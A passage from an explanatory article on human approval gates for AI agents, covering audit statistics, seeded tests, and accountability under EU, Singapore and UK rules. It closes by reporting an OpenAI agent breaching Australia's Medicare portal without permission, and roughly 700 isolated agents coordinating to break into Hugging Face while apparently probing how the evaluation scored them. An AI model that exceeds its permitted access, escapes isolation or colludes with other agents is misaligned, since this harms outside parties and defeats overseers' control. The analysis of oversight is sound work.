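| Few reversals | The agent makes few mistakes | Nobody looks for mistakes, or nobody can undo them |

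*Governance Best Practices*, an online guide for agent developers, says that a sharp rise in escalations is a sign of unexpected agent behaviour, and that many reversals are a sign that the agent has the wrong degree of autonomy. Both are reasonable places to start an investigation. The guide does not explain what a low reversal rate means. A low rate would be especially misleading for payments, because a company can rarely reverse a transfer to a fraudster.

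Review time is more useful for disproving a claim than for supporting one. For example, a clerk who approved a payment four seconds after opening the request did not phone the supplier first.

A log that counts only approvals can also make users seem to have stopped supervising an agent when they still interrupt it. According to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent proceed without approving each step more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often.

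### Selective labels

A company that wants to know its gate's error rates needs a label for each action, harmful or harmless. The gate itself affects which labels the company can get:

| What happened to the action | Human judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ran without review | None | Known if somebody discovers harm |
| Escalated and approved | Approve | Known if somebody discovers harm |
| Escalated and rejected | Reject | Never happened |
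| Denied by the gate | None | Never happened |

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes come from people whom judges considered safe enough to release. Medicine has a similar problem, called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to Begg and Greenes's 1983 work on diagnostic tests that researchers had checked for accuracy only in patients selected for a definitive examination.

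After a clerk rejects a payment, the company can often find out whether the rejection was correct by phoning the real supplier and asking who owns the bank account. Decisions to deny bail can't be checked this way, because nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Checking also works less well when an agent proposes deleting files that nobody seems to need, since the harm might appear only when someone looks for them.

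Statisticians can sometimes fill in missing labels by giving extra weight to similar labelled cases. This requires every kind of case to have some chance of being labelled. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) says this assumption is rarely reasonable, because people consistently decide the easiest cases the same way. With a fixed threshold, actions below it have no chance of receiving a human judgement because they never reach a reviewer.

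Reviewers can also base decisions on information they don't record. A clerk may reject a payment because the person on the phone hesitated, and not write this down. The approved payments are then safer than rejected ones with identical records, so it would be wrong to predict one group's outcomes from the other's. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring such factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

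A company can avoid some of these problems by first running the agent in shadow mode, where the agent only makes recommendations and a person carries out every action. *Governance Best Practices* recommends this for an agent's first weeks. The log then contains a human decision for each proposal, including those that would later fall below the threshold. The company saves no labour during this period, and the quality of the decisions depends on the people who make them.

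### Comparing two groups of reviewers

A randomised trial can show which of two review methods works better even when nobody knows how many requests were harmful. D'Amour (2025) explains this result in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. It comes from work by Ben-Michael and colleagues on bail decisions.

In an invented example, a company tests a new approval screen by randomly assigning 1,000 requests to it and 1,000 to the old one:

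| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected requests | 30 | 45 |
| Frauds found later among approved payments | 8 | 3 |

Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of frauds. If five fewer got through with the new screen, its users must have stopped about five more. They rejected 15 more requests, so about ten of those extra rejections were mistakes. The company can calculate both differences without finding out whether any particular rejected payment was fraudulent.

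The calculation assumes that frauds among the approved payments are discovered, and that one decision does not affect the outcome of another. The numbers are also too small for a firm conclusion, since chance could plausibly produce a difference of 8 to 3.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method compares software with people by using differences in how strict reviewers are. Suppose one clerk approves 970 of 1,000 randomly assigned requests and a stricter clerk approves 900. The company removes the 70 requests with the highest risk scores from the first clerk's 970 approvals, leaving 900. If these contain fewer frauds than the stricter clerk's 900, the scorer was better than that clerk at choosing which additional requests to reject. The method uses only payments that went through, so their outcomes can be known.

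### Random audits and the rule of three

Neither comparison covers the actions that ran without review. If the invoice agent and the company's other agents propose 100,000 actions a month and the gate escalates 2,000, the other 98,000 run. To estimate how many of these were harmful, the company can thoroughly investigate a random sample of them, which gives every action that ran a chance of receiving a label.

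An audit of 500 actions that finds no harm does not show that there was none. Let p be the true share of harmful actions. Each randomly chosen action is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n are harmless is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

The upper limit for p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

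When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If the true share were above 3/n, an audit of n actions would find at least one harmful action more than 95% of the time.

| Harmless actions audited | Upper limit | Harmful actions among 98,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 588 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | about 59 |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives a hospital example that closely resembles an approval gate. A hospital without enough heart-monitoring beds puts its low-risk patients in ordinary beds, and none of the first 100 comes to harm. Under the rule, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

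The upper limit on the gate's false negative rate is much higher. Suppose the 60 payments that the clerks rejected were all harmful, and the clerks approved no harmful ones. If another 588 harmful actions ran without review, the gate missed 588 of 648, or 91%. After a clean audit of 5,000, the miss rate could still be as high as about 50%. In both cases, the true rate could be zero. The audit limits the share of all actions that are harmful, but even a tiny share of 98,000 can be large compared with 60.

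The auditor must also be able to recognise harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harmful events before accepting a report that there were none. An auditor who only compares invoices with payments will miss a forged invoice. If the audit method detects half of harmful actions, finding no harm in a sample of 500 provides only as much evidence as finding none in 250 with a method that detects all harm, and the limit rises to 1.2%, or 1,176 actions.

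At ten minutes each, auditing 500 actions takes about 83 hours, and auditing 5,000 takes about 833. A company can spread the work over time. If twelve monthly audits of 500 actions find no harm, together they put an upper limit of 0.05% on the harm rate, provided the rate stays the same throughout. A new model version or a new type of fraud could make the older results irrelevant.

If the audit finds one harmful action in a sample of 500, the best estimate of the harmful rate is 0.2%, or 196 actions a month, and the upper limit at the same confidence is about 0.95%, or 930 a month. The company should then look for the cause, since a single fault may have affected many similar actions.

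Sampling more heavily from actions that scored just below the threshold helps a company decide whether to move it. If 8,000 of the 98,000 actions fall in that range and an audit of 500 of them finds none harmful, the estimated upper limit for harmful actions in the range is about 48. The audit provides no evidence about the other 90,000, which could include a fraudulent payment that received a low score because of a forged email.

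Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have published a random audit of the actions their gates let through. Somebody had noticed each of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, and a classifier may recognise such actions more easily than harm that everyone missed.

### Seeded tests

Seeded testing, in which a company plants fake harmful requests among real ones, directly measures how often reviewers catch harmful requests. Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers was a one-time test of this kind, but companies can run such tests throughout the year.

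If clerks catch 30 of 40 fake payments, their measured detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 86%. The interval contains the true rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. If the true rate were 60%, the standard error for 40 tests would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40), or about 0.077, so a result of 75% would be about 1.96 standard errors too high. The same calculation for a true rate of 86% puts the result about 1.96 standard errors too low. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many tests. For example, catching 120 of 160 would give an interval from 68% to 81%.

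The result applies only to the kinds of fraud in the tests. Clerks who notice a changed account number may still miss an invoice for goods that never arrived. The tests should therefore cover different kinds of fraud, including some that are as hard to detect as the best real forgeries.

Reviewers may learn to recognise test requests, for example because the fake suppliers have no payment history or the requests always arrive on Monday. Suppose reviewers recognise 20 of 40 test requests and reject all of those, but catch only 10 of the other 20. The company would measure a detection rate of 75%, when the reviewers' rate for real fraud is closer to 50%. Tests are harder to spot when they are copies of old genuine requests with one detail changed.

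An automatic reviewer can have the same problem if its developers adjust it to known test cases. When Apollo Research tested auto mode, it withheld one set of attacks from Anthropic. Anthropic used the other attacks to strengthen the classifier, which then caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had not seen.

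Frequent tests can change the behaviour they measure. If 10 of the 2,000 monthly requests are harmful, adding 40 fake ones makes bad requests about five times as common, and clerks who see more of them may stay more alert. This is useful while the tests continue, but the measured catch rate may be higher than the rate after testing stops. Clerks may also resent being tested, particularly if a miss affects their pay, and may reject more honest payments in response.

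The software has to label each test in the log but hide the label from the clerk. Without the label, the 30 caught tests would count as genuine rejections and lower the month's approval rate from 97% to 95.6%.

A large number of tests cannot make up for an unrealistic setting. In a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approve or deny a programming agent's commands. Over more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three. That estimate is precise for the game, but players know that threats are coming and have only 60 seconds. Anthropic's testers, who were not looking out for threats, missed more than six in seven.

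### Checking scores against outcomes

Once the company has reliable outcomes, it can check whether its risk scores are calibrated, but checking only the payments that clerks approved would give the wrong answer. Suppose the scorer correctly assigns a 2% probability of fraud to 1,000 escalated payments, of which 20 are fraudulent. A careful clerk rejects 18 of the frauds and about 20 honest payments. The 962 approved payments include only 2 frauds, or 0.2%, so the scores seem ten times too high. If the company lowered them to match, it would send fewer payments to the clerk who was stopping the fraud.

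The company should include the rejected payments after finding out who owned the accounts. For actions below the threshold, it can use the random audits, but it will need many, because a score of 0.001 predicts only one harmful action in 1,000. Reports of fraud from suppliers and banks cost less than audits, but they arrive late and may never cover small losses.

### Replaying a different threshold

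If the log contains the score of every action, the company can apply a different threshold to past actions and see which rulings would have changed. It can easily calculate the change in the number of reviews, but the effect on harm is harder to estimate because people might have decided differently under the new threshold and some outcomes are missing.

Suppose a higher threshold would have let 800 of the month's 2,000 escalated payments run without review, and each of the 800 was for $10,000. Clerks had approved 790 of them and rejected 10. The 790 would have been paid either way. The company would have saved $4,000 in reviews at $5 each, but making the ten rejected payments could have caused between $0 and $100,000 in additional losses.

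D'Amour describes the same problem in lending. A refused loan leaves no repayment record, so nobody can tell how a more generous system would have performed on those applicants. The data can provide only a range, found by assuming first that all the missing cases turned out well and then that they all turned out badly. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also derives ranges for cases where human decision-makers had information that the records lack. Phoning the ten suppliers could reduce the range for the payments to a single figure.

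The company can rerun its scorer to find which payments a lower threshold would have escalated, but it can't know which of them its clerks would have approved. Suppose the lower threshold would have escalated another 3,000 payments, four of which later proved fraudulent. At the 75% detection rate from the seeded tests, the clerks would have stopped about three of the four. That rate might have fallen, though, if they had reviewed 5,000 requests a month instead of 2,000.

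Replay is least reliable when a ruling changes what the agent does next. In auto mode, a blocked agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. If the gate had denied the $10,000 payment, the invoice agent might have asked the clerk for help, proposed two payments of $5,000 or moved on to the next invoice. The log contains none of these actions because the denial never happened. Replay would count the fraud as prevented even if the agent would have sent the money in two parts.

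The statistical methods that D'Amour discusses assume that the decision on one case does not affect the outcome of another. This is reasonable for two borrowers who have never met, but it often fails for two steps of the same agent's task. A trial comparing two thresholds should therefore choose one at random for each task and use it for every step.

*Shall We Approve?* avoids the problem by running the agent again with each approval method. In most of its comparisons, only the approval step changes. When a method blocks a command, the software undoes the command's effects and gives the agent the reason. The agent can then continue, up to a total of 60 steps. The test of Claude Code's auto mode used the agent's own program but replaced the Claude classifier model with gpt-5.6-luna, so its results may not match what Claude Code's users experience.

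New runs take more time and computing power than replaying a log, and they need a safe copy of the systems the agent uses. A company could copy its accounts software and simulate the bank. It would also have to decide how the simulated fraudster responds when the gate holds a payment, and the old log would contain few examples to guide that choice.

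## Who is accountable for a gated action

A recorded approval shows whose account approved an action, but does not by itself make the reviewer accountable. The reviewer may have seen a misleading screen, had no real power to refuse, or approved something other than what ran. Much of the responsibility then lies with whoever designed the screen, set the threshold or decided what happens to unanswered requests. The EU AI Act, Singapore's guidance on agents and the UK's financial regulator all place the main duties on organisations and their managers, not on the reviewer.

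### Attribution, answerability and liability

If the $10,000 goes to a fraudster, people may ask "who is responsible?" and mean different things:

- **Attribution** concerns who proposed, approved and carried out the payment.
- **Answerability** concerns who has to explain it, and to whom.
- **Liability** concerns who pays for the loss or receives a punishment.

The person who approved an action, the person who must explain it and the party that bears the loss can all be different. Suppose the clerk approved the payment without phoning the supplier. The approval is attributable to the clerk, but the head of finance may have to explain to the board why one clerk could release money to a changed account. The company bears the loss, because it usually still owes the real supplier $10,000.

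Logs are most useful for attribution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify some conduct. The forum, which could be a manager, an auditor, a court or a parliament, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A log supplies only some of these elements:

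| Bovens's element | In the payment example | What the log can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The clerk, a manager or the company | Who approved the payment and, if recorded, who set the policy |
| Forum | The head of finance, an auditor or a court | Nothing |
| Duty to explain | The clerk's job description, or a law | Nothing |
| Conduct | Approving the payment without a phone call | The approval, the screen and the time spent |
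| Questions | "Why did you not phone?" | Facts to ask about |
| Judgement | The clerk was careless | Evidence, but not the standard of care |
| Consequences | Retraining, dismissal or a fine | Nothing |

A company could keep a flawless log and still have no accountability, because nobody with the power to act ever reads it.

Bovens also discusses the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding any one person to account for a decision when many people contributed to it. A forum can treat the organisation as the actor, hold the person at the top answerable for everyone below, hold every member equally responsible, or judge each person by their own contribution. Only the last approach needs a detailed record of who did what. For example, a court can order a company to pay a supplier without knowing which clerk approved the payment.

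### From a recorded approval to an accountable approver

A manager who points to the approval entry and blames the clerk is relying on an argument with several unstated premises:

1. The clerk approved the payment.
2. The payment that ran was the one the clerk approved.
3. The clerk knew, or could reasonably have found out, why the payment was dangerous.
4. The clerk was free to reject the payment and had time to check it.
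5. Checking such payments was the clerk's job, and the clerk owed an explanation to someone entitled to judge it.

If all five premises are true, the clerk is accountable for the approval. A good decision record can support premises 1 and 2, and a copy of the screen helps support premise 3. Premise 4 depends partly on facts outside the log, such as how many requests the clerk had to answer that day and what happened to colleagues who delayed payments. Premise 5 depends on the clerk's duties.

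Premises 3 and 4 resemble conditions in Mo, Kang and colleagues' *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025), which describes two ways of assigning responsibility by causation. The intention standard requires that a person chose freely and actually knew the relevant facts. The negligence standard requires only that the person caused the damage and that the consequence was reasonably foreseeable. A clerk who never suspected fraud would not be responsible under the first standard but could be under the second, because a changed account number is a well-known warning sign.

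The five premises together imply only that the clerk is answerable for approving the payment. They don't settle whether the manager who gave the clerk 80 requests a day is answerable too.

TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by an executive at the networking company Extreme Networks, argues that a record of what an agent did reveals very little about why, or about what shaped the decision. Extreme Networks has a commercial interest in how businesses automate their networks, but the distinction is sound and also applies to reviewers. A log entry reading "approved by D. Okafor" supports premise 1 but does not settle the other four.

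### Four cases that test the argument

**A misleading summary.** The screen shows "Hartley Paper, regular supplier, $10,000, matches purchase order" but leaves out the new account number. The clerk approves, and premise 3 fails. Whoever chose what the screen shows has the most to explain. Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment caught far more malicious actions with a fuller screen, so a company that chooses a short description cannot fairly blame its clerks for what they miss as a result. If the agent wrote the summary, the company also has to explain why it let the agent describe the action that the clerk was supposed to check. The clerk keeps some responsibility if the account number was one click away and the clerk was trained to check it.

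**A score just below the threshold.** A $10,000 payment to a known account has a 0.06% chance of being fraudulent. The threshold for escalation is 0.067%, so the payment runs and turns out to be fraudulent. Premise 1 fails because nobody approved the payment. The person who set the threshold is accountable for the policy, not for this one payment. Even if the scorer is perfectly calibrated, about six in 10,000 payments with this score will be fraudulent. The decision was reasonable despite the loss because, with the costs used earlier, running the payment had an expected cost of $6.00, while a careful review would have cost $6.60.

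The same defence fails if a manager raised the threshold to 1% to save labour. Suppose 1,000 payments of $10,000, each with a 0.5% chance of fraud, then run without review. The company saves about $6,000 in reviews and mistaken rejections but loses about $45,000 to fraud that a careful clerk would have prevented. To hold the manager to account, the company needs a record of who changed the threshold, when, and why, which a log of payments alone would not contain.

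Suppose the clerk is on leave, nobody answers the request, and the software automatically approves it after 24 hours. A badly designed log might name the clerk as the approver because the system had assigned them the request. Premises 1 and 4 both fail, and responsibility moves to whoever decided that unanswered requests should be approved. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations to deny an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. A clerk who was on duty and ignored the request would still have to explain that, but the log needs a separate entry type for it because ignoring a request is different from approving a payment.

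**A change after approval.** The clerk approves $10,000 to the account ending 2046, but the payment service sends it to the account ending 7718, so premise 2 fails. A record of the exact payment approved would clear the clerk, and comparing it with the release entry would show where the change happened. The developers have to explain why the gate accepted an approval for a different payment, as Arslan's system once did. If an intruder made the change, they caused the loss, but the company may still have to explain why its software allowed the change.

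An audit log can help to defend a reviewer or to blame one. A clerk who phoned the supplier, wrote down the answer and approved the right payment has good reason to want a complete record.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can absorb blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator is held responsible despite having had little control over what the system did, and this protects the system's reputation.

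One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a control room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Much of the blame nevertheless fell on the operators. A clerk who reads "supplier verified" is in a similar position if the software shows those words whenever the supplier's name is on file.

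Elish also examines the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice. Approval gates hand over control in much the same way. They process the easy cases automatically and pass people the ones that are hardest for software, often with no more information than the software had.

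The term "crumple zone" fits a blamed reviewer who had limited control, but not a clerk who had the time, the supplier's number and the authority to wait. Accident investigators separate the two situations with a substitution test, asking whether another competent person in the same position would probably have done the same. A company that plants fake requests can answer this with data. If most of its clerks approve a fake payment like the fraudulent one, punishing the clerk who approved the actual fraud will not fix the problem. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so blaming any one of them would have been pointless.

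### Green's critique and the case for naming approvers

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) extends the criticism from individual accidents to the rules that require oversight. Green examined 41 policies and found two main faults. People are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. The policies also make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms, because having a human reviewer creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms cause.

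Green proposes moving the burden to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification democratically. A company has no equivalent of this public review, but its board could require the first two steps. Before an agent made any payments, the finance department would have to show why an agent should pay suppliers and what share of planted frauds its clerks catch.

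One argument for naming approvers is that people who expect to explain a decision have a reason to take care over it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* with students on a simulated flight task. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to make errors by following the automated aid. However, Kupfer and colleagues' study of personnel selection found no significant effect from stressing people's responsibility. Naming an approver may help if someone will ask them about the decision, but may do little if the name is only recorded on a form.

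Accountability can also make reviewers too cautious. If a clerk gets into trouble for approving a fraud but never for rejecting an honest payment, it is safest for the clerk to reject anything unusual. Assuming, as earlier, that stopping an honest payment costs $50, a rise in mistaken rejections from 2% to 20% would raise their average cost from $1 to $10 per honest payment reviewed. A fair system would therefore ask clerks to explain both kinds of error, and judge them by how they checked the payment as well as how it turned out.

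A named approver also gives people someone to appeal to. If a clerk rejects a supplier's payment, the supplier can ask the clerk what evidence would change the decision. After an automatic denial, there may be nobody with the authority to reconsider. The possibility of appeal is a good reason to name an approver even if that person catches few frauds, but it does not show that the gate is safe.

Green's argument shows that a company should not get credit for having a human approver until it has evidence that the approver can do the job. It does not show that companies should remove human approval. The reply is strongest where all five premises hold.

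### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that covers listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, as well as safety components of certain products. It distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, from the deployer, which uses it at work. Four articles bear on approval and logging:

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
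|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider, which may leave some measures to the deployer | Design the system so that people can understand it, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority and support; keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

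Under Article 14, the system should help its overseers stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, a deployer that names a reviewer with no training or no authority to refuse has broken its own duty. The Act gives the reviewer no separate duty, and its fines for breaching these obligations fall on the provider or deployer. For large companies, the fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

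Article 12 requires records that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it doesn't list the fields to record. Logs for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, must however identify the people who verified a match. Article 14 also generally requires at least two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a provider could arguably satisfy Article 12 with a log that omits the approver's name.

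Six months is the minimum period for keeping logs, and other laws can change it. A supplier fraud or dispute may come to light later, so a company that deletes its logs at six months could lose the evidence it needs to clear or blame its clerk.

None of the four articles applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The invoice agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category even then, because paying a company's suppliers is not on the Act's list. The list's financial entries cover assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, and exclude AI for detecting financial fraud. If the company used an agent to decide on loans to individuals, the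 duties would apply.

### Singapore's framework and the FCA's paper

IMDA's framework applies to AI agents in any sector, whereas SAFR is a proposal for finance. The IMDA framework is guidance without penalties, and it mostly sets out what organisations "should consider". But it is clear that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people in them, remain accountable for what the agents decide and do.

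Under the framework, leaders set the permitted uses and the escalation process, product teams design, test and monitor the agent, security teams set basic protections and run attack tests, and users follow the policies and report faults. In the four cases, this makes leaders responsible for the threshold and the product team responsible for the screen. In an example from the accounting firm PwC Singapore, specialists review each draft that the AI system produces, but the person who owns a use of AI remains accountable for ensuring suitable human oversight. The owner therefore still answers for the review process after a reviewer approves a draft.

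IMDA names payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. For high-risk actions, it suggests that reviewers write a justification before they approve or reject. It also recommends that organisations audit their reviewers, for example by tracking how often they reject or modify an action and how long they take. It treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign that reviewers are approving actions automatically. When an outside company supplies the agent, IMDA advises organisations to set out each side's obligations in the contract. Those terms could determine who pays if a fault in the supplier's gate releases the wrong payment.

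The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI in financial services* on 19 October 2026, with examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervisory work and its contacts with firms. According to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the examples create no new requirements. Regulated firms are already responsible for the AI they develop, buy and use, including its outputs. A bank that bought its invoice agent from another company would still be responsible for the agent's outputs.

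The FCA's view of human review is close to Green's. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), a summary by another law firm, reports a warning that adding human review does not automatically reduce risk. The review can become a box-ticking exercise, and it can give firms false comfort while problems with the model or its governance continue. Senior managers must understand the risks well enough to oversee them and take reasonable steps to manage them, but the FCA does not expect them to become technical specialists. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* adds that the FCA expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems.

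Under existing UK law, the FCA can take action against a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in the manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A senior manager at a bank who approved the threshold could therefore face a penalty even if no clerk had done anything wrong. To defend the decision, the manager would want a record of the costs, error rates and test results that supported the threshold at the time.

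The FCA also found firms that could not produce such a record. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes the FCA's examples. Some firms added governance only after deploying AI tools, which left gaps in accountability. Others had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, so they lacked documents an auditor could check. A log of individual payments would not fill that gap, because it would not cover decisions made before the first payment.

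### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without permission. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

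| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent obtains public and non-public data from the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 84 |
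| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal had a vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Its records showed that one of its own agents had carried out the breach, and roughly what the agent had obtained. The agent's activity had been in the records since June, but nobody recognised it as a breach until August.

The records were weaker evidence of what had not happened. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. That statement rests on OpenAI's own review, so an outsider would want to compare it with the portal's records. The agency's own check confirmed the vulnerability, but that does not show whether anyone accessed patients' data.

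Information Age mentions nobody who approved the agent's entry to the portal, so there was no reviewer to blame. The people with decisions to explain were those who ran an agent without the usual safeguards and those who decided when and how to notify Australia. OpenAI answered for them publicly when Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee on AI in October, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that OpenAI could choose at the time whether to tell the government at all.

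Being answerable for the incident has not led to liability. The Australian Federal Police had not started an investigation or prosecution by 10 November because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, on the news aggregator Head Topics. OpenAI was unlikely to face consequences, according to the same article. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident unacceptable but described its direct effects as minor.

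The government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident but has not released the full report. Albanese presented mandatory reporting as settled, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) asks the government only to "consider" it. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Head Topics reports that companies that notify the authorities promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties, which would give them a reason to search their logs.

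The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that it would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This is closer to Mo and colleagues' negligence standard than to their intention standard. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Under such a law, a company's defence would depend heavily on records of its tests, its safeguards and the warnings it received before the incident.

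### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Services Australia, by contrast, learned of its breach only because OpenAI wrote to it.

OpenAI published a technical report in August. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published a separate study, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. These records identified the company behind the attack and also showed that the agents had worked together, which reviewers could easily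 have missed in separate logs of each agent's actions.

The reasons for the attack are less certain. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers. Even messages written during the attack may leave out what influenced the models.

Agents have no jobs or money to lose and no legal duties, so tracing actions to 700 agents does not identify 700 accountable parties. It is more useful to ask who at OpenAI decided that the isolation was strong enough, who was responsible for watching the agents, and what these people knew when the evaluation began. The answers cannot be found in messages between agents. Finding them requires records of design decisions, risk assessments and staff warnings, and a forum that can demand those records.

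Two such forums have become involved. In September 2026, US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach. A Senate investigation can demand documents and testimony, but it cannot convict a company or award damages. The same month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed a wider investigation of AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it.
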